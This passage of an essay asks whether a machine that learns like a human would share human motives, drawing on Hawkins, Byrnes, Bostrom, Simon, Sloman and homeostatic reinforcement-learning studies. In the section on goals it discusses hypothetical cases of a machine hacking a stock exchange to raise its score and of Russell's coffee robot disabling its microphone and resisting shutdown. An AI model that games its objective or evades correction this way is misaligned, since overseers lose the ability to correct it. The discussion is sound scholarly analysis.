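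The mathematician David Mumford (2026), in *AIs and Humans with Agency*, thinks the social part of this education takes about twenty years. Around four or five, children begin to grasp that other people have minds of their own. They play cooperatively, remember particular events in their lives and look forward to others, but they can't yet make complicated plans. That ability develops fully in adolescence. Over the same period, long connections to the frontal lobe gain a coating of myelin, the insulation that lets them work properly. Mumford thinks children who play so that everyone has fun are using essentially the same understanding as an employee who works well with colleagues. He regards giving a machine this understanding as a huge project, but doesn't call it impossible.

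### Turning the tables

Everett cites the work of Stephen Levinson's group at the Max Planck Institute for Psycholinguistics as evidence that culture affects how people think as well as what they think about. The group's best-known experiments, from the 1990s, concern how people remember where things are.

Dutch and English speakers usually say that the fork is to the left of the plate. Speakers of Tzeltal, a Mayan language, in the hilly Mexican district of Tenejapa would more naturally say that it is uphill or downhill of the plate, and they use these terms as fixed directions even on level ground. Levinson's group tested whether this difference affects people when they aren't talking. They showed each participant a row of toy animals on a table and asked her to remember it. She then turned around to face a second table and set up the animals in the same way.

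Because she has turned 180 degrees, "the same way" has two meanings. Suppose the animals originally faced her right, which was also uphill. She can make them face her right again, which is now downhill, or make them face uphill again, which is now to her left. Dutch speakers mostly kept right and left, and Tzeltal speakers mostly kept uphill and downhill. Levinson concluded that people's usual way of describing space had shaped how they remembered it.

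The psychologists Peggy Li and Lila Gleitman objected in 2002 that the groups differed in more than language, including their surroundings during the test. They ran a version of the task with English-speaking Americans and varied what they could see. When a small toy landmark stood at the same end of both tables, English speakers tended to keep the animals facing it, which looked like the Tzeltal pattern. So the difference between the groups might reflect which cues were useful in each place, and people everywhere might be able to think in both ways.

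Levinson and colleagues replied that Li and Gleitman had confused facing the animals towards a toy on the table with facing them uphill, which give the same answer after a half-turn. The answers differ after a quarter-turn, and in that test the group's Dutch participants appeared to be following the toy. The group also reported that it could not reproduce an effect of testing people outdoors. Li, Gleitman and others later tested Tzeltal speakers on tasks with only one right answer, and found that they could use their own left and right well when the task required it.

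What survives on both sides is a difference in which solution people reach for first when either will do. That is a real influence of culture on thought, or at least of something that varies with culture, but it is poor support for premise 4. The Dutch and the Tzeltal speakers all think as humans do, whichever way their animals face. The experiments also suggest that people may acquire a habit of thought from how those around them talk, and talk is the one part of human culture that language models get in quantity. (A Tzeltal speaker has to keep track of which way is uphill all day in order to speak properly, and a model can learn the words without ever doing that.)

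### Bryson on loneliness and disgrace

The computer scientist Joanna Bryson gives a different reason for thinking that social ties separate people from machines, as part of her argument against making robots legally responsible for their actions. Law deters people partly because it hurts to be isolated in prison and to lose social standing after a conviction. Bryson argues that this kind of suffering runs through the whole of a social animal, and that engineers could not add its equivalent to a modular artefact, one assembled from separate parts.

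A solicitor disgraced for stealing from a client sleeps badly, avoids his friends, rereads old letters for signs that people already suspected him, and can't concentrate on a crossword. An engineer could give a robot a counter that goes up whenever people shun the robot, and a rule that it should try to keep the counter low. But being shunned would not affect how the robot solved crosswords, and someone could remove the counter without changing anything else.

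This is a better argument than a list of feelings that computers lack, because it explains why adding them one by one might fail. But it depends on the machine being modular. Engineers build systems from separable parts so that they can understand and repair them, but training doesn't divide a neural network so neatly. Bryson's case against building machines that suffer is partly about good design. She advises engineers not to build a machine for which isolation would be pervasively bad. If they could build one, whether such machines ever exist depends on whether everyone follows her advice.

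### Knowing a norm and minding it

The main objection to this is that a language model can acquire a culture without being brought up, because people wrote the culture down. Tenenbaum (2026) points out that language lets us learn from people who lived long before we were born. A model learns from them too, and it can explain why the guest praised the soup and why she would have been franker with a student.

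Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025), in *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, accept that models carry a great deal of human culture but draw nearly the opposite conclusion. They argue that a large model is a new way for people to use information that other people have accumulated, and that it is a mistake to see it primarily as an intelligent agent. A library also holds a great deal of human culture without being an agent.

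Unlike a library, a model can apply what it has absorbed to a case nobody has written about, but it may still state a norm correctly and fail to act on it. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, finds that leading models match humans on many tests of reasoning about other minds, though some apparent successes probably come from test material leaking into the training data. It also reports a gap between describing what people think and using that knowledge when dealing with them. Mumford gives the example of an experiment in which an AI system ran an office vending machine. As a prank, an employee asked it for a one-inch cube of solid tungsten. The system treated the request as a sign of demand, ordered a supply of cubes, and ran out of money when they didn't sell.

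Better training could close that gap without making a machine mind when it breaks a norm. Someone who minds has a motive to put things right, even if no one will find out. Li and colleagues describe an experiment in which three-year-olds who believed they had damaged another person's property showed signs of guilt, took responsibility and tried to make amends. By five, children also showed more guilt and more willingness to repair the harm when a member of their own group had caused it than when an outsider had.

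Li and colleagues interpret guilt as a person seeing herself as her group sees her and agreeing with its judgment. One way to distinguish this from concern for her reputation is to study what people do when no one is watching. In one study, five-year-olds sometimes shared with a needy child even though no one would know. The result is modest, and Li and colleagues say the question needs more studies of unobserved children, but it suggests what to look for in a machine. A language model usually apologises for its mistakes, but this is weak evidence of guilt, because people apologise constantly in the writing it learned from and its developers rewarded politeness. Stronger evidence would be the model going back to repair a mistake even though this hindered its assigned task and nothing in its instructions or training had rewarded doing so.

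It is harder to settle whether minding being in the wrong changes how people think as well as what they do. The best evidence that it does may be the effort people put into excusing themselves. Li and colleagues mention adults who persuade themselves that an unethical act was not so bad, or who avoid learning its consequences. Someone who didn't mind being in the wrong would have no need to reason this way in private. A model can write an excellent excuse for a user, but it would have no reason to make one up for itself unless it had some stake in its own innocence.

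One objection is that guilt doesn't seem necessary for thinking as humans do. A con man may know his victims' norms in detail, feel no guilt about breaking them, and still think much as his victims do, which is how he predicts them. A defender of premise 4 can reply that the con man minds many other things, such as being poor, being laughed at, and going to prison. He lacks one social motive out of many, while the machine in premise 2 lacks all of them.

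## The case that a human-like learner would have no human motives

Hawkins, the brain theorist who defends premise 2, thinks learning can be separated from wanting, although babies seem to learn partly by wanting things. In his view, different parts of the brain handle the two, so an engineer could copy the part that learns and leave out the rest.

In the *Jeff Hawkins* episode of the Lex Fridman Podcast, Hawkins defined intelligence as the ability to learn a model of the world. He had never picked up the water bottle in front of him, but he could predict how the cap would turn and the sound it would make as it came loose. If it had turned the other way, he would have been surprised, looked more closely and corrected his model. He thinks this learning happens in the neocortex, the wrinkled outer sheet that makes up about three-quarters of the human brain. In his theory, the neocortex contains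 about 150,000 small columns that each learn their own models, and a person's conscious perception results from something like a vote among them.

In *A Thousand Brains*, Hawkins argues that a model of the world doesn't produce desires, writing that "a map has no motivations on its own". He holds that drives come from older parts of the brain, so a machine built on the principles of the neocortex would learn as people do but want nothing until its designers deliberately added a goal. He told Fridman that such machines would still be conscious, though different from us. Seth takes roughly the opposite view, that consciousness probably depends on being alive.

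### The tiger in the field

Hawkins imagines a conversation between the two parts of the brain. The older part says it is hungry. The neocortex answers that two places nearby have had food in the past, one reached by following a river and the other by crossing an open field where some tigers live. It mentions the tigers as calmly as the river. The older part associates tigers with danger, so it releases cortisol and other chemicals that in effect order the neocortex to drop the idea of crossing the field.

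The conversation is a figure of speech, but made-up numbers can show the same process. Suppose the map gives the river route a 50 per cent chance of food, and the field route a 90 per cent chance of food and a 5 per cent chance of a tiger. The drives supply a separate list of values, say 10 for food and minus 1,000 for a tiger. Multiplying each chance by its value and adding the results gives 5 for the river and minus 41 for the field, so the animal follows the river. A wildlife photographer might instead value a tiger at plus 100. The field then comes to 14 against the river's 5, so the photographer crosses the field, using the same map.

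This is the most precise sense in which learning and wanting are separate. Learning determines the chances but not the values, so someone could replace all the values without changing any of the chances. A machine could therefore know everything a person knows about food and tigers while valuing nothing that a person values. If its list of values were blank, every route would score zero and it would have no basis for choosing one, much like the patient in the Edge essay who could not decide on lunch.

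### Learning and steering

Many neuroscientists reject the division of the brain into a new part that thinks and an old part that wants. Hawkins gives the crocodile as an animal without a proper neocortex, but crocodiles and birds have a closely related structure called the pallium. One comparison of the bird pallium with the primate neocortex found no obvious difference in intelligence for the same number of neurons. The neocortex is much larger in humans than in chimpanzees, but so are the cerebellum and the thalamus, which Hawkins counts as old. The neocortex also depends on regions like these for much of what people credit to it, including language.

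Steve Byrnes, whom Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* describes as a physicist turned AI safety researcher, accepts these objections but still thinks Hawkins is right in spirit. He divides the brain by whether each part learns from scratch, regardless of when it evolved. The learning subsystem starts out useless, like a neural network filled with random numbers, and improves with experience. It takes up more than 90 per cent of the brain and includes the neocortex, the cerebellum and several other regions that Hawkins would call old. The steering subsystem, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, doesn't learn from scratch. Evolution equipped it to treat pain as bad and eating when hungry as good, and its signals train the learning subsystem.

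Researchers who accept this division say the learning part became more powerful by repeating the same modules, much as engineers enlarge a neural network. They say the steering part did so by adding many specialised types of cell, as one would expect if each drive needs its own wiring.

Crocodiles are no problem for this version, because a crocodile's pallium can be a learning part too. This version also strengthens premise 2. Byrnes traces all human desires to the steering subsystem, including compassion and the wish to be someone children look up to, so a machine with only the learning part would have none of them. A reader of Hawkins, by contrast, might hope that the older brain supplies only greed and fear, and that a machine modelled on the neocortex would be curious and kind.

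Byrnes admits that this leaves a puzzle about social motives. The steering part responds to popularity, but it is far too simple to work out who is popular. The learning part can represent that information, though popularity makes no difference to it. He has some guesses about how the brain connects the two parts, and he calls the lack of a full account a gaping hole.

The neuroscientist Pessoa raises a deeper difficulty. In a summary of his 2013 book *The Cognitive-Emotional Brain*, he argues that the brain integrates emotion with cognition, so there is no clean line between them. For example, a region at the side of the prefrontal cortex brings the two together, and the amygdala, which textbooks associate with emotion, also has other functions. Winkielman, Inzlicht and Harmon-Jones (2015) accept that the wiring is intertwined but reply that the functions can still be separate. They cite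 very simple inputs that trigger emotional and motivational reactions, which then guide a person's thinking.

Their reply seems right for machines. A phone uses the same chip to handle photographs and music, yet its owner can delete all the music without losing a photograph. Tangled wiring shows that evolution didn't build a learner without wants, but it doesn't show that an engineer couldn't build one.

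### Why a useful machine needs goals

Hawkins agrees that a machine that wants nothing would not be much use. People who sent a team of robots to build a settlement on Mars would be annoyed if the robots lay in the sun instead. He treats adding goals and safeguards as ordinary engineering, like the system in his car that brakes when he fails to. Byrnes thinks that specifying the goals is the hard part and that nobody yet knows how to do it.

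Suppose the Mars robot has a learner that proposes plans and a judge that scores them. If the judge understood the world, it would be a second learner and would need its own judge, so it has to be fairly simple. But the robot will need a lubricant for a gear in the colony's oxygen machine, and a simple judge can't recognize a lubricant.

Byrnes thinks the brain solves this by working backwards. The judge begins with a high score for the finished colony. When the learner pictures an oxygen machine that leads to the colony, the judge stores a high score for that pattern of activity, and later does the same for the gear, then the lubricant. The judge never has to represent what the patterns mean. This explains how one goal can generate thousands of smaller ones, but it works only if someone has already written a rule that recognises a finished colony.

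The rule could easily be wrong. Byrnes imagines a company that scores its machine on the share price alone and is pleased with the results until the machine learns that hacking the stock exchange raises the price more than selling things does. The stored scores can also come to differ from those the rule would give. Byrnes's example is Hawkins, who wants the neocortex to thwart the old brain and has a section in *A Thousand Brains* on how it can.

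These problems make it less likely that engineers could give a machine exactly the human motives they intended, and more likely that the machine would end up with motives nobody intended, some of which look human. Byrnes uses an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, in which a robot's only goal is to fetch coffee. The robot predicts that if it hears its owner ask for tea instead, the coffee will never arrive, so a plan that includes switching off its microphone scores higher than one that doesn't. By similar reasoning, almost any goal gives a capable machine a motive to avoid being switched off.

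That only slightly resembles the human desire to stay alive, though it may look like an exception to premise 2. The robot avoids being switched off only so that it can deliver the coffee, and it has no reason to stay on afterwards, while a person who has finished all her tasks still wants to go on living.

### Any goal with any intelligence

The philosopher Nick Bostrom stated a general form of this claim in 2012, calling it the orthogonality thesis. He argued that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal, meaning a goal that an agent pursues for its own sake. By "intelligence" he meant skill at predicting, planning and finding means to ends. A machine could be better than any human at all of these and want only to calculate more digits of pi. The thesis includes the word "almost" because there are exceptions. A thermostat can't want world peace because it can't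 represent it, and an intelligent machine that wanted above all to be stupid would soon make itself less intelligent.

The best philosophical objection is that reasoning can show us what to want as well as how to get it. Derek Parfit described a man who cares about his own pain as anyone does, except when it will come on a future Tuesday. He would choose agony on Tuesday over a mild ache on Wednesday. He is not mistaken about any fact, including how much the agony will hurt, yet Parfit thought his preference irrational. If Parfit was right, thinking clearly enough about pain should lead the man to see that the day of the week makes no difference, and his preference should change. A very intelligent machine might likewise see that calculating digits of pi is not worth a lifetime. It might even conclude that friendship is worth having, and start to want friends.

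Bostrom can reply that a man who doesn't care about pain on future Tuesdays may still be an excellent planner. He could book every painful dental appointment for a Tuesday and never miss one. If he counts as irrational, that only shows that someone can plan well without being fully rational. Bostrom allows that there might be moral facts that move anyone who fully grasps them. But a machine could lack the faculty needed to grasp them and still plan very well.

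This saves the thesis by keeping "intelligence" narrow, which is fair enough for Bostrom's purpose, since a machine's power would come from planning. But it makes premise 4 harder to deny. If people can see that some things are worth wanting and the machine can't, then a defender of premise 4 has found a difference in how they think.

The thesis also supports premise 2 less than it first appears to. It concerns which combinations of intelligence and final goals are possible, and a taste for strawberries and gossip is one of the goals it allows. So it shows that a human-like learner *need not* have human motives, but gives no reason to think that it won't. It also counts slightly against premise 3, because if any goal can go with any intelligence, human goals can too.

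### The debate over a list of ingredients

Researchers who want to build a human-like learner have to decide whether to give it motives. In 2017, Lake, Ullman and colleagues proposed a list of ingredients for such a learner in *Building machines that learn and think like people*. The first two, intuitive physics and intuitive psychology, appear in infancy. Babies expect objects to be solid and to go on existing, and they expect other people to have goals and beliefs.

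Most of the other ingredients concern learning itself. People learn by building models of what causes what, whereas the neural networks of the time mainly recognised patterns. People also form new ideas by combining old ones, and what they have already learned makes new things easier to learn. They can use their causal models quickly by mixing careful planning with faster habits.

One of the paper's test cases was Frostbite, an old video game in which the player jumps between ice floes to build an igloo. People learn it within minutes. Lake and colleagues observed that someone who has learned the game can switch at once to a different goal, such as getting the lowest possible score or dying as fast as possible. This is Hawkins's map on a small scale, since the player keeps her model of the game and changes only what she values. But it doesn't show that she could have learned the game without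 valuing anything, since she presumably wanted to win or to please the experimenter.

The list includes no motives. The journal printed the article with 27 commentaries, and several commentators objected to this omission. Güss and Dörner (2017), in *The importance of motivation and emotion for explaining human cognition*, argued that the real strength of human intelligence lies in how motivation, emotion and cognition interact. They observed that people start to feel uneasy when their attempts at a problem keep failing. They also thought that an account of anger has to include how it changes what a person perceives, plans and wants. If so, a machine without anger would lack these effects as well as the feeling.

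In his commentary on Lake and colleagues, the psychologist Robert Sternberg said that artificial intelligence had split early on into two kinds of research. One studied what people can do at their best, such as reasoning about causes or playing games. The other studied how people often do think, and produced PARRY, a simulation of a paranoid person, and Weizenbaum's ELIZA. Sternberg put Lake and colleagues firmly in the first group and objected that they had left out the kind of thinking the second group studied. His example was the American presidential election of 2016, which he thought both Republicans and Democrats would agree did not show good thinking. He added that clever people are at least as prone to foolishness as everyone else, and may be more so because they don't expect it of themselves.

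Güss and Dörner thought emotions made people's thinking stronger, while Sternberg focused on how they make it worse. Both could be right, and either effect would support premise 4 without weakening premise 2 much. Sternberg could accept that a machine with every item on the list would learn physics and games very well without any human motives, though he would deny that it thought the way voters do.

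Lake and colleagues replied that emotion belongs in any complete account of human thought, but that they had chosen ingredients engineers could hope to add within a few years. They did not see how to turn a description of unease into a formal version that would work in a program. They suggested, as a possible start, giving a machine people's everyday theory of emotion, which holds that achieving a goal makes someone happy and that unhappy people cry, hunch their shoulders and say they're fine.

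This suggestion adds emotions to what the machine models. A machine with such a theory could predict that a disappointed child will cry, just as it could predict that a tower of blocks will fall, without being disappointed itself. Lake and colleagues accepted that human-like experiences of emotion would take more than recognising and labelling faces, but what they proposed adding was mainly better modelling. Their reply therefore does not challenge premise 2 with regard to emotion.

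### Choosing what to learn

Lake and colleagues conceded more on exploration. Several commentators, including some who build robots that learn as children do, pointed out that nobody can prepare a lesson for everything a robot will need to know. Roboticists therefore give their machines intrinsic motivation, meaning a reward for exploration or learning itself. In reply, Lake and colleagues wrote that people could not acquire their rich models of the world without a motive of this kind. They had already written in their original article that children arrive with "the ability and the desire" to uncover hidden causes, but they included only the ability in their list of ingredients.

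Hawkins's account has a similar gap. He says that people learn through movement, and that they learn a new house by walking from room to room and opening the doors. Something has to determine which door to open next, or whether to open any. He says that a bottle cap draws his attention when it turns the wrong way, but a map alone does not direct attention. Its mistakes remain until somebody goes and looks, so Hawkins's learner needs at least a motive to look.

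The tiger example began with a finished map, so the chances and the values were separate when the animal chose a route. Over a lifetime they are connected, because what an animal values affects where it goes, and where it goes affects what it learns. Two learners with the same method but different values would therefore end up with different maps. For example, an animal that always follows the river will never find out that the tigers left the field last year.

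Byrnes also argues that any learner that can act needs more than predictive accuracy to choose its actions. Suppose a system keeps whichever of its predictions come true. If predicting "I will raise my arm" moves the arm, the prediction comes true, but "I will keep my arm still" would have come true as well. The system therefore needs some other basis for choosing between them. He thinks a similar point applies to thought. To solve a hard problem, a thinker has to break it into parts, try out ideas and give up on dead ends, and she can learn which of these habits are worth keeping only if some results count as better than others. This is one reason Byrnes became less enthusiastic about using a learner with no rewards as a safe tool, though he doesn't claim to have proved that it couldn't work.

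A language model in its first stage of training has little need for motives because it doesn't choose what it reads. People have already done the exploring and written down what they found. But this means that learning is easiest to separate from wanting in a learner that, unlike a person, doesn't explore. Human-like learning includes active exploration, so a machine that learned that way would have to want something.

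A machine that learns like a human might still want nothing human. A curious machine could seek out a strawberry to discover what eating one is like. After a few it could predict the result and would move on, whereas people eat strawberries every summer knowing how they taste. Psychologists disagree about how far this difference goes. In *A critique of motivation constructs to explain higher-order behavior*, Murayama and Jach argue that people read motivation into regularities in their behaviour and experience, and that it is not a single cause of what they do. They think researchers should study the underlying mental computations. André and Baumeister (2025) reply that no computation can eliminate wanting, because a reward is rewarding only to someone who wants and likes it. They add that sexual desire is not primarily a quest for information.

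If André and Baumeister are right, curiosity could lead a machine to learn much as people do without giving it most human wants. How closely its learning resembled a person's would depend on what it was curious about. It could explore a house without any interest in the people who lived there, but it would need some interest in people to learn to speak as babies do.

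## Whether human motives could be built in

Curiosity might lead a machine to taste a strawberry, but its makers would probably have to build in a desire for strawberries to make it want them every summer. Premise 3 is that they won't build in such desires, which would be much easier to believe if doing so were impossible.

In *The Imitation of Man by Machine*, a 1963 article in Science, the psychologist Ulric Neisser wrote that anyone who expects machines to think as people do has misunderstood human thought. He described three features of human thinking that he found in no existing or planned program. It is part of a lifelong process of growth and development. It is closely tied to emotions from the start and never entirely loses that connection. Almost everything people do, including thinking, serves several motives at once.

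Simon quoted this list in 1967 and agreed that it was right about the programs of the time. He then tried to show how a program could have emotions and mixed motives, but left growth "to another paper". He aimed to explain human behaviour, but because he did so with mechanisms a programmer could write, his theory also works as a design.

### Taking turns

People can attend to only about seven familiar items at any moment, so Simon treated the mind as a device that does roughly one thing at a time. If such a device has several needs, it must have ways of stopping work on one of them. A woman looking for a flat might stop because she has found exactly what she wanted, or because she has found one that is good enough. She might also run out of time and take the best she has seen, or give up after trying every agent in town. Simon called the last two impatience and discouragement, and noted that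 chess programs already had rules of this kind.

If she gets hungry during a viewing, she can add eating to a queue of goals and finish the viewing first. This works as long as her needs together take up only a small part of her day and she feels each one early enough. Hunger has to start while her body still has enough energy stored to last through a search for food. One activity can also serve several goals, as when a speaker explains something while watching his listeners' faces to see whether he is impressing them. Simon thought that programs looked single-minded mainly because programmers had given them so few things to consider.

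A queue alone can't deal with emergencies such as an oncoming car, so Simon added a process that constantly monitors for sudden noises, falling bodily reserves and alarming memories, and can interrupt whatever the system is doing. He identified this interruption with much of what people call emotion. He assumed that the feelings people report come from the bodily arousal that follows an interruption, but said little more about them. He admitted that his theory probably didn't cover being moved by music.

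The theory does explain some familiar facts. A new cyclist keeps breaking off conversation to attend to the road. With practice, the alarm fades as the interruptions become rarer, and the cyclist can talk and balance at the same time. Emotion should be strongest where things change quickly and unpredictably, and for most people, the least predictable things are other people. This would explain why being with others stirs up more emotion than carpentry does, and why an experienced salesman is calmer with customers than a beginner.

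Interrupts cover only part of Neisser's point about emotion, though. Someone who is worried about offending her boss keeps writing her email, but more cautiously, and reads it four times before sending it. Dreyfus accused Simon of leaving out this guiding role of emotion.

Simon's system can learn which events should interrupt it and how to respond to them. But a child also comes to want things she didn't want before, such as privacy, and neither the queue of goals nor the interrupts explain how a new kind of goal is added.

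### The robot nursemaid

In *'Noncognitive' States and Processes*, the philosopher Aaron Sloman accepted the complaint that AI programs usually serve one top-level goal, while people have many hopes, fears and principles that interfere with one another. He thought programmers could deal with this, but only after answering questions such as what produces new motives and how one motive should affect the pursuit of another.

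*A Proposal for a Study of Motive Processing* (Beaudoin and Sloman, 1991) describes how a mind could handle competing goals. The mind first gives each new goal a quick, rough score for importance and urgency, called its "insistence". A filter then keeps out goals that score too low, and it can become stricter when the person is busy with something vital. Only goals that pass the filter can compete for proper thought about how much they matter, how soon it will be too late, what they would take, and whether this is a good moment. Because the first score is rough, the filter sometimes keeps out a goal that matters or lets through one that doesn't. A surgeon may not notice her thirst for hours, and a mourner may be unable to stop thinking about a parking ticket.

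They planned to test these ideas on a simulated nursemaid in charge of robot babies. The babies can fall into ditches, run out of battery or become ill, and the infirmary can reasonably hold three. If too many share a room, some turn into thugs who hit the others, and the nursemaid has to isolate them until they calm down. If a baby dies while she is arranging to rescue it, she has to drop that goal, work out which of her other plans depended on it, and have the body removed before it makes the rest ill. Beaudoin was still writing the program at the time, so the scenario shows the problems a mind with many motives has to handle, but not that a machine can handle them.

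Beaudoin and Sloman also argued that motives often have no common scale. A swim is good for a man's health and lunch is good for his friendships, but there may be no fact about how many swims a lunch is worth. If he chose by giving every option a number, then preferring the swim to lunch and lunch to a film would mean preferring the swim to the film. They said people's choices don't always follow this rule. If so, a machine that ranks everything by a single score would lack something Neisser's third feature involves, however many goals went into the score.

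### Hunger in numbers

A single score can still produce surprisingly lifelike behaviour when the needs are bodily. Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, started from homeostasis, the process by which a body keeps quantities such as temperature and blood sugar within the range it needs to survive. Each quantity has a target, and the drive D measures how far the body as a whole is from its targets:

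D = (sum of |target − level|ⁿ)^(1/m)

The reward for an action is the amount by which it reduces D, so an action that increases D has a negative reward, or punishment.

If n is 4 and m is 2, the drive D is the square root of the sum of the fourth powers of the shortages. An animal that is short of food by 3 units and of water by 1 has a drive of the square root of 81 + 1, or about 9.06. If it eats one unit of food, its drive falls to the square root of 16 + 1, or about 4.12, so the reward is about 4.93. If it drinks one unit of water instead, its drive falls only to 9, so the reward is about 0.06.

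An animal that was short of water by 1 but not hungry would get a reward of 1 for the same drink. Hunger temporarily makes water almost worthless to the hungry animal. Keramati and Gutkin wanted this effect because real needs compete in the same way, and they cite evidence that hunger suppresses sexual behaviour. Once the hungry animal has eaten two units, it is short of food and water by 1 each, so the next unit of either is worth about 0.41. It has met its needs roughly in order of urgency, as in Simon's queue, without being given a rule about taking turns.

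An animal that has everything it needs has a drive of 0. If it then eats 2 units, its drive rises to 4, so the reward is −4. A program rewarded this way stops eating when it is full and starts again when its body has used up the food, whereas a program that only earned points for food would never stop.

Defining reward as a fall in drive creates a problem because rises and falls cancel out. An animal that starved for a week and then feasted would earn the same total reward as one that ate every day, provided both started and finished at the same levels. Keramati and Gutkin proved that the problem disappears if the animal gives later rewards less weight than earlier ones. The behaviour that earns the most reward is then the one that keeps the body closest to its targets, with later deviations also given less weight.

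Their theory also explains why animals sometimes act before they need anything. Each day for eight days, researchers gave animals a signal and then an injection of alcohol, which lowers body temperature. The animals learned to respond to the signal in a way that offset the cooling. On the ninth day they got the signal without the alcohol, and their temperature rose above normal. A simulated agent learned the same habit when it was rewarded only for staying near its target temperature.

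Keramati and Gutkin suggested that animals estimate from taste how much good a food will do them, since digestion is too slow to be a useful guide. This would explain why animals like saccharine, which contains no energy, and why thirsty animals in another experiment did not learn to peck a key that sent water straight to their stomachs. Engineers could use the same idea to build something like a liking for strawberries. A robot that estimated a food's value from its sweetness would pursue sweet tastes even when they did not replenish its reserves.

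Researchers have recently put drives like these into agents that learn with neural networks. The first simulation in *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior* (Yoshida and Man, 2025) is based on experiments in which one capuchin monkey has food and can share it through a mesh with another that has none. Each simulated agent has either high or low energy. At each step, a high-energy agent has a 10 per cent chance of dropping to low energy, and it stays there until it gets food. The agent with the food can either eat or pass food to its partner. A run ends if either agent has low energy for ten steps in a row.

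Yoshida and Man rewarded the agent that had the food only for reducing its own drive. It learned to eat at almost every step and hardly ever passed any to its partner, because its reward did not depend on its partner's hunger. The runs therefore stayed short, although they could have lasted up to 2,000 steps. Engineers have already given machines hunger in the narrow sense of a drive.

The disagreement with Beaudoin and Sloman about whether motives share a common scale is still open. *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a review, mentions a design in which each need has its own learner and the learners compete over what to do next. This is closer to a mind whose motives have no common scale, though the design still needs some way to decide which learner wins.

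### The television problem

A warm, fully charged robot would get no reward from these drives for looking behind a door. Engineers who want it to look can add curiosity, most simply by rewarding prediction error. The robot predicts what it will see or hear next and gets a reward equal to the size of its mistake. Familiar things then give it no reward, so it seeks out things that surprise it.

But a thing can be surprising because it is random. Suppose a room contains a piano and a television showing static. As the robot learns to predict the piano, its errors fall from 10 to 6, 3, 1 and 0. Its error for the static stays at 8, since nobody can learn to predict static. After trying each once, the robot expects an error of about 8 from the television and only 6 from the piano, so it watches the television indefinitely.

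One answer, which the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed in 1991, is to reward the robot for improving its predictions. The reward is now the drop in its error, so the piano earns it 4, then 3, 2 and 1, while the static earns it nothing. The robot learns the piano and then looks for something else. It would also put aside a book that was far too hard, because its large errors wouldn't shrink. In practice the robot has to judge its progress from a few attempts, so a lucky run of guesses about the static can look like learning.

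This partly captures the growth that Simon set aside. What the robot finds rewarding depends on what it already knows, so its interests should change over time, often from easier things to harder ones. But its underlying aim never changes, whereas a girl who takes up chess out of curiosity may, a year later, want to beat her brother instead.

Curiosity also has to fit in with the other drives. *Interoceptive machine framework* (2026) argues that a machine's internal needs should govern when and how it explores, rather than being just one more reward alongside novelty. Animals seem to work roughly this way. In experiments, rats learned about mazes even when nothing rewarded or punished them, and Simon concluded that such learning happens mainly when no strong unrelated drive is active. A robot built this way would explore mainly when it had no more pressing needs.

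### How to want to be liked

Social motives are harder to build. In the *Proceedings of the Symposium on Agents that Want and Like* (AISB, 2005), the symposium's chair, Lola Cañamero, wrote that researchers had left social motivation mostly unexplored. One difficulty is that no sensor can measure popularity the way a sensor can measure a battery's charge.

Byrnes's puzzle about how the steering part of the brain can respond to popularity has the same source. *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2026), which revises a 2024 proposal, describes the obstacle more exactly. Everything a person learns takes the form of unlabeled patterns. If Jun tells you that Xiu thinks you're cute, your brain stores that news as one pattern among a vast number, and the steering part somehow has to respond to that one with pleasure.

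Byrnes's answer starts with crude detectors present from birth. The brainstem can respond to something that scuttles like a spider without any concept of a spider, and it can likewise respond to faces, voices and the way people walk. When one of the detectors for people fires, it switches on a signal that in effect means another person is involved.

Next, a simple learning process detects which patterns in the learning part tend to occur when the signal is on. Those patterns can later switch the signal on by themselves. This is why someone can shudder when told there is a spider behind her, and why just thinking about a friend can switch on the signal. Attention keeps this learning accurate. If she is daydreaming about a singer when a spider appears, her brain first draws her attention to the spider, so she doesn't learn to shudder at the singer.

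The third step is the most ingenious and the least certain. Byrnes suggests that when the signal comes on, the brain briefly stops attending to the state of its own body. If the learning part represents a feeling at that moment, the steering part can treat it as the other person's. The steering part would then have a rough reading of what someone else feels, without any understanding of that person.

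He then proposes a circuit that makes it rewarding when people we like feel good and when people we hate feel bad. Producing the wish to be liked needs almost no extra machinery. The circuit responds most strongly at moments such as when a friend, Ahmed, makes eye contact with you, and Ahmed is usually thinking about you then. So a drive that rewards you for Ahmed's pleasure will often reward you for his pleasure at the thought of you. This doesn't require the steering part to compute who is popular. In *Social drives 1*, a follow-up, Byrnes traces much of people's concern with status and norms to the same circuit.

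Byrnes says his confidence falls as the proposal goes on, and he calls the specific circuits speculative and oversimplified at best. Even if Byrnes is wrong about the brain, an engineer could try the design in a machine. The proposal would also partly explain why people mind breaking a norm when nobody is watching. If merely thinking about a friend can switch the signal on, imagining her disappointment could hurt even when she will never find out.

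Yoshida and Man tested a much simpler social drive. In a second simulation, the agent moves along a corridor of five squares, with food at one end and a hungry partner stuck at the other. Each agent has a "face", a set of five numbers computed from its energy level, using the same rule for both. The agent can learn to read energy from a face by comparing its own face with its own energy, and it then reads its partner's face the same way. This resembles Byrnes's third step, because the agent understands its partner's state through its own.

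Some agents could see their partner's face, or what it implied about the partner's energy, but earned rewards only for their own. With a trained reader, these pairs lasted about 350 steps on average. A partner that started at its target level and never got any food would last about 333, so the information made practically no difference. For other agents, Yoshida and Man added half of the partner's estimated drive to the agent's own. Those pairs lasted about 2,100 steps, and between 2,600 and 2,800 if the agent could also take its partner's state into account in choosing what to do. (Oddly, even an untrained reader raised the figure to between about 1,100 and 1,600 for agents with the shared drive, so accurate reading accounts for only part of the gain.)

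Half was enough in the monkey simulation because the expected gain from passing the food was larger than the expected loss. Low energy gives a drive of about 3.00 and high energy about 0.05. Suppose the agent with the food has high energy and its partner has low energy. The agent would gain nothing by eating. Passing the food would gain it half of the 2.95 fall in its partner's drive, or about 1.5, but would carry a 10 per cent risk of its own energy dropping, an average loss of about 0.3. With no share in its partner's drive, the agent would face that loss and gain nothing.

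These results also bear on Lake and colleagues' suggestion that engineers could start by giving a machine people's everyday theory of emotion. Some agents had a very simple theory of that kind. They knew their partner was hungry, but they had nothing to gain or lose from its hunger, and they let it starve. At least in this small world, understanding a need did not produce a wish to meet it, so the designers had to add the wish separately.

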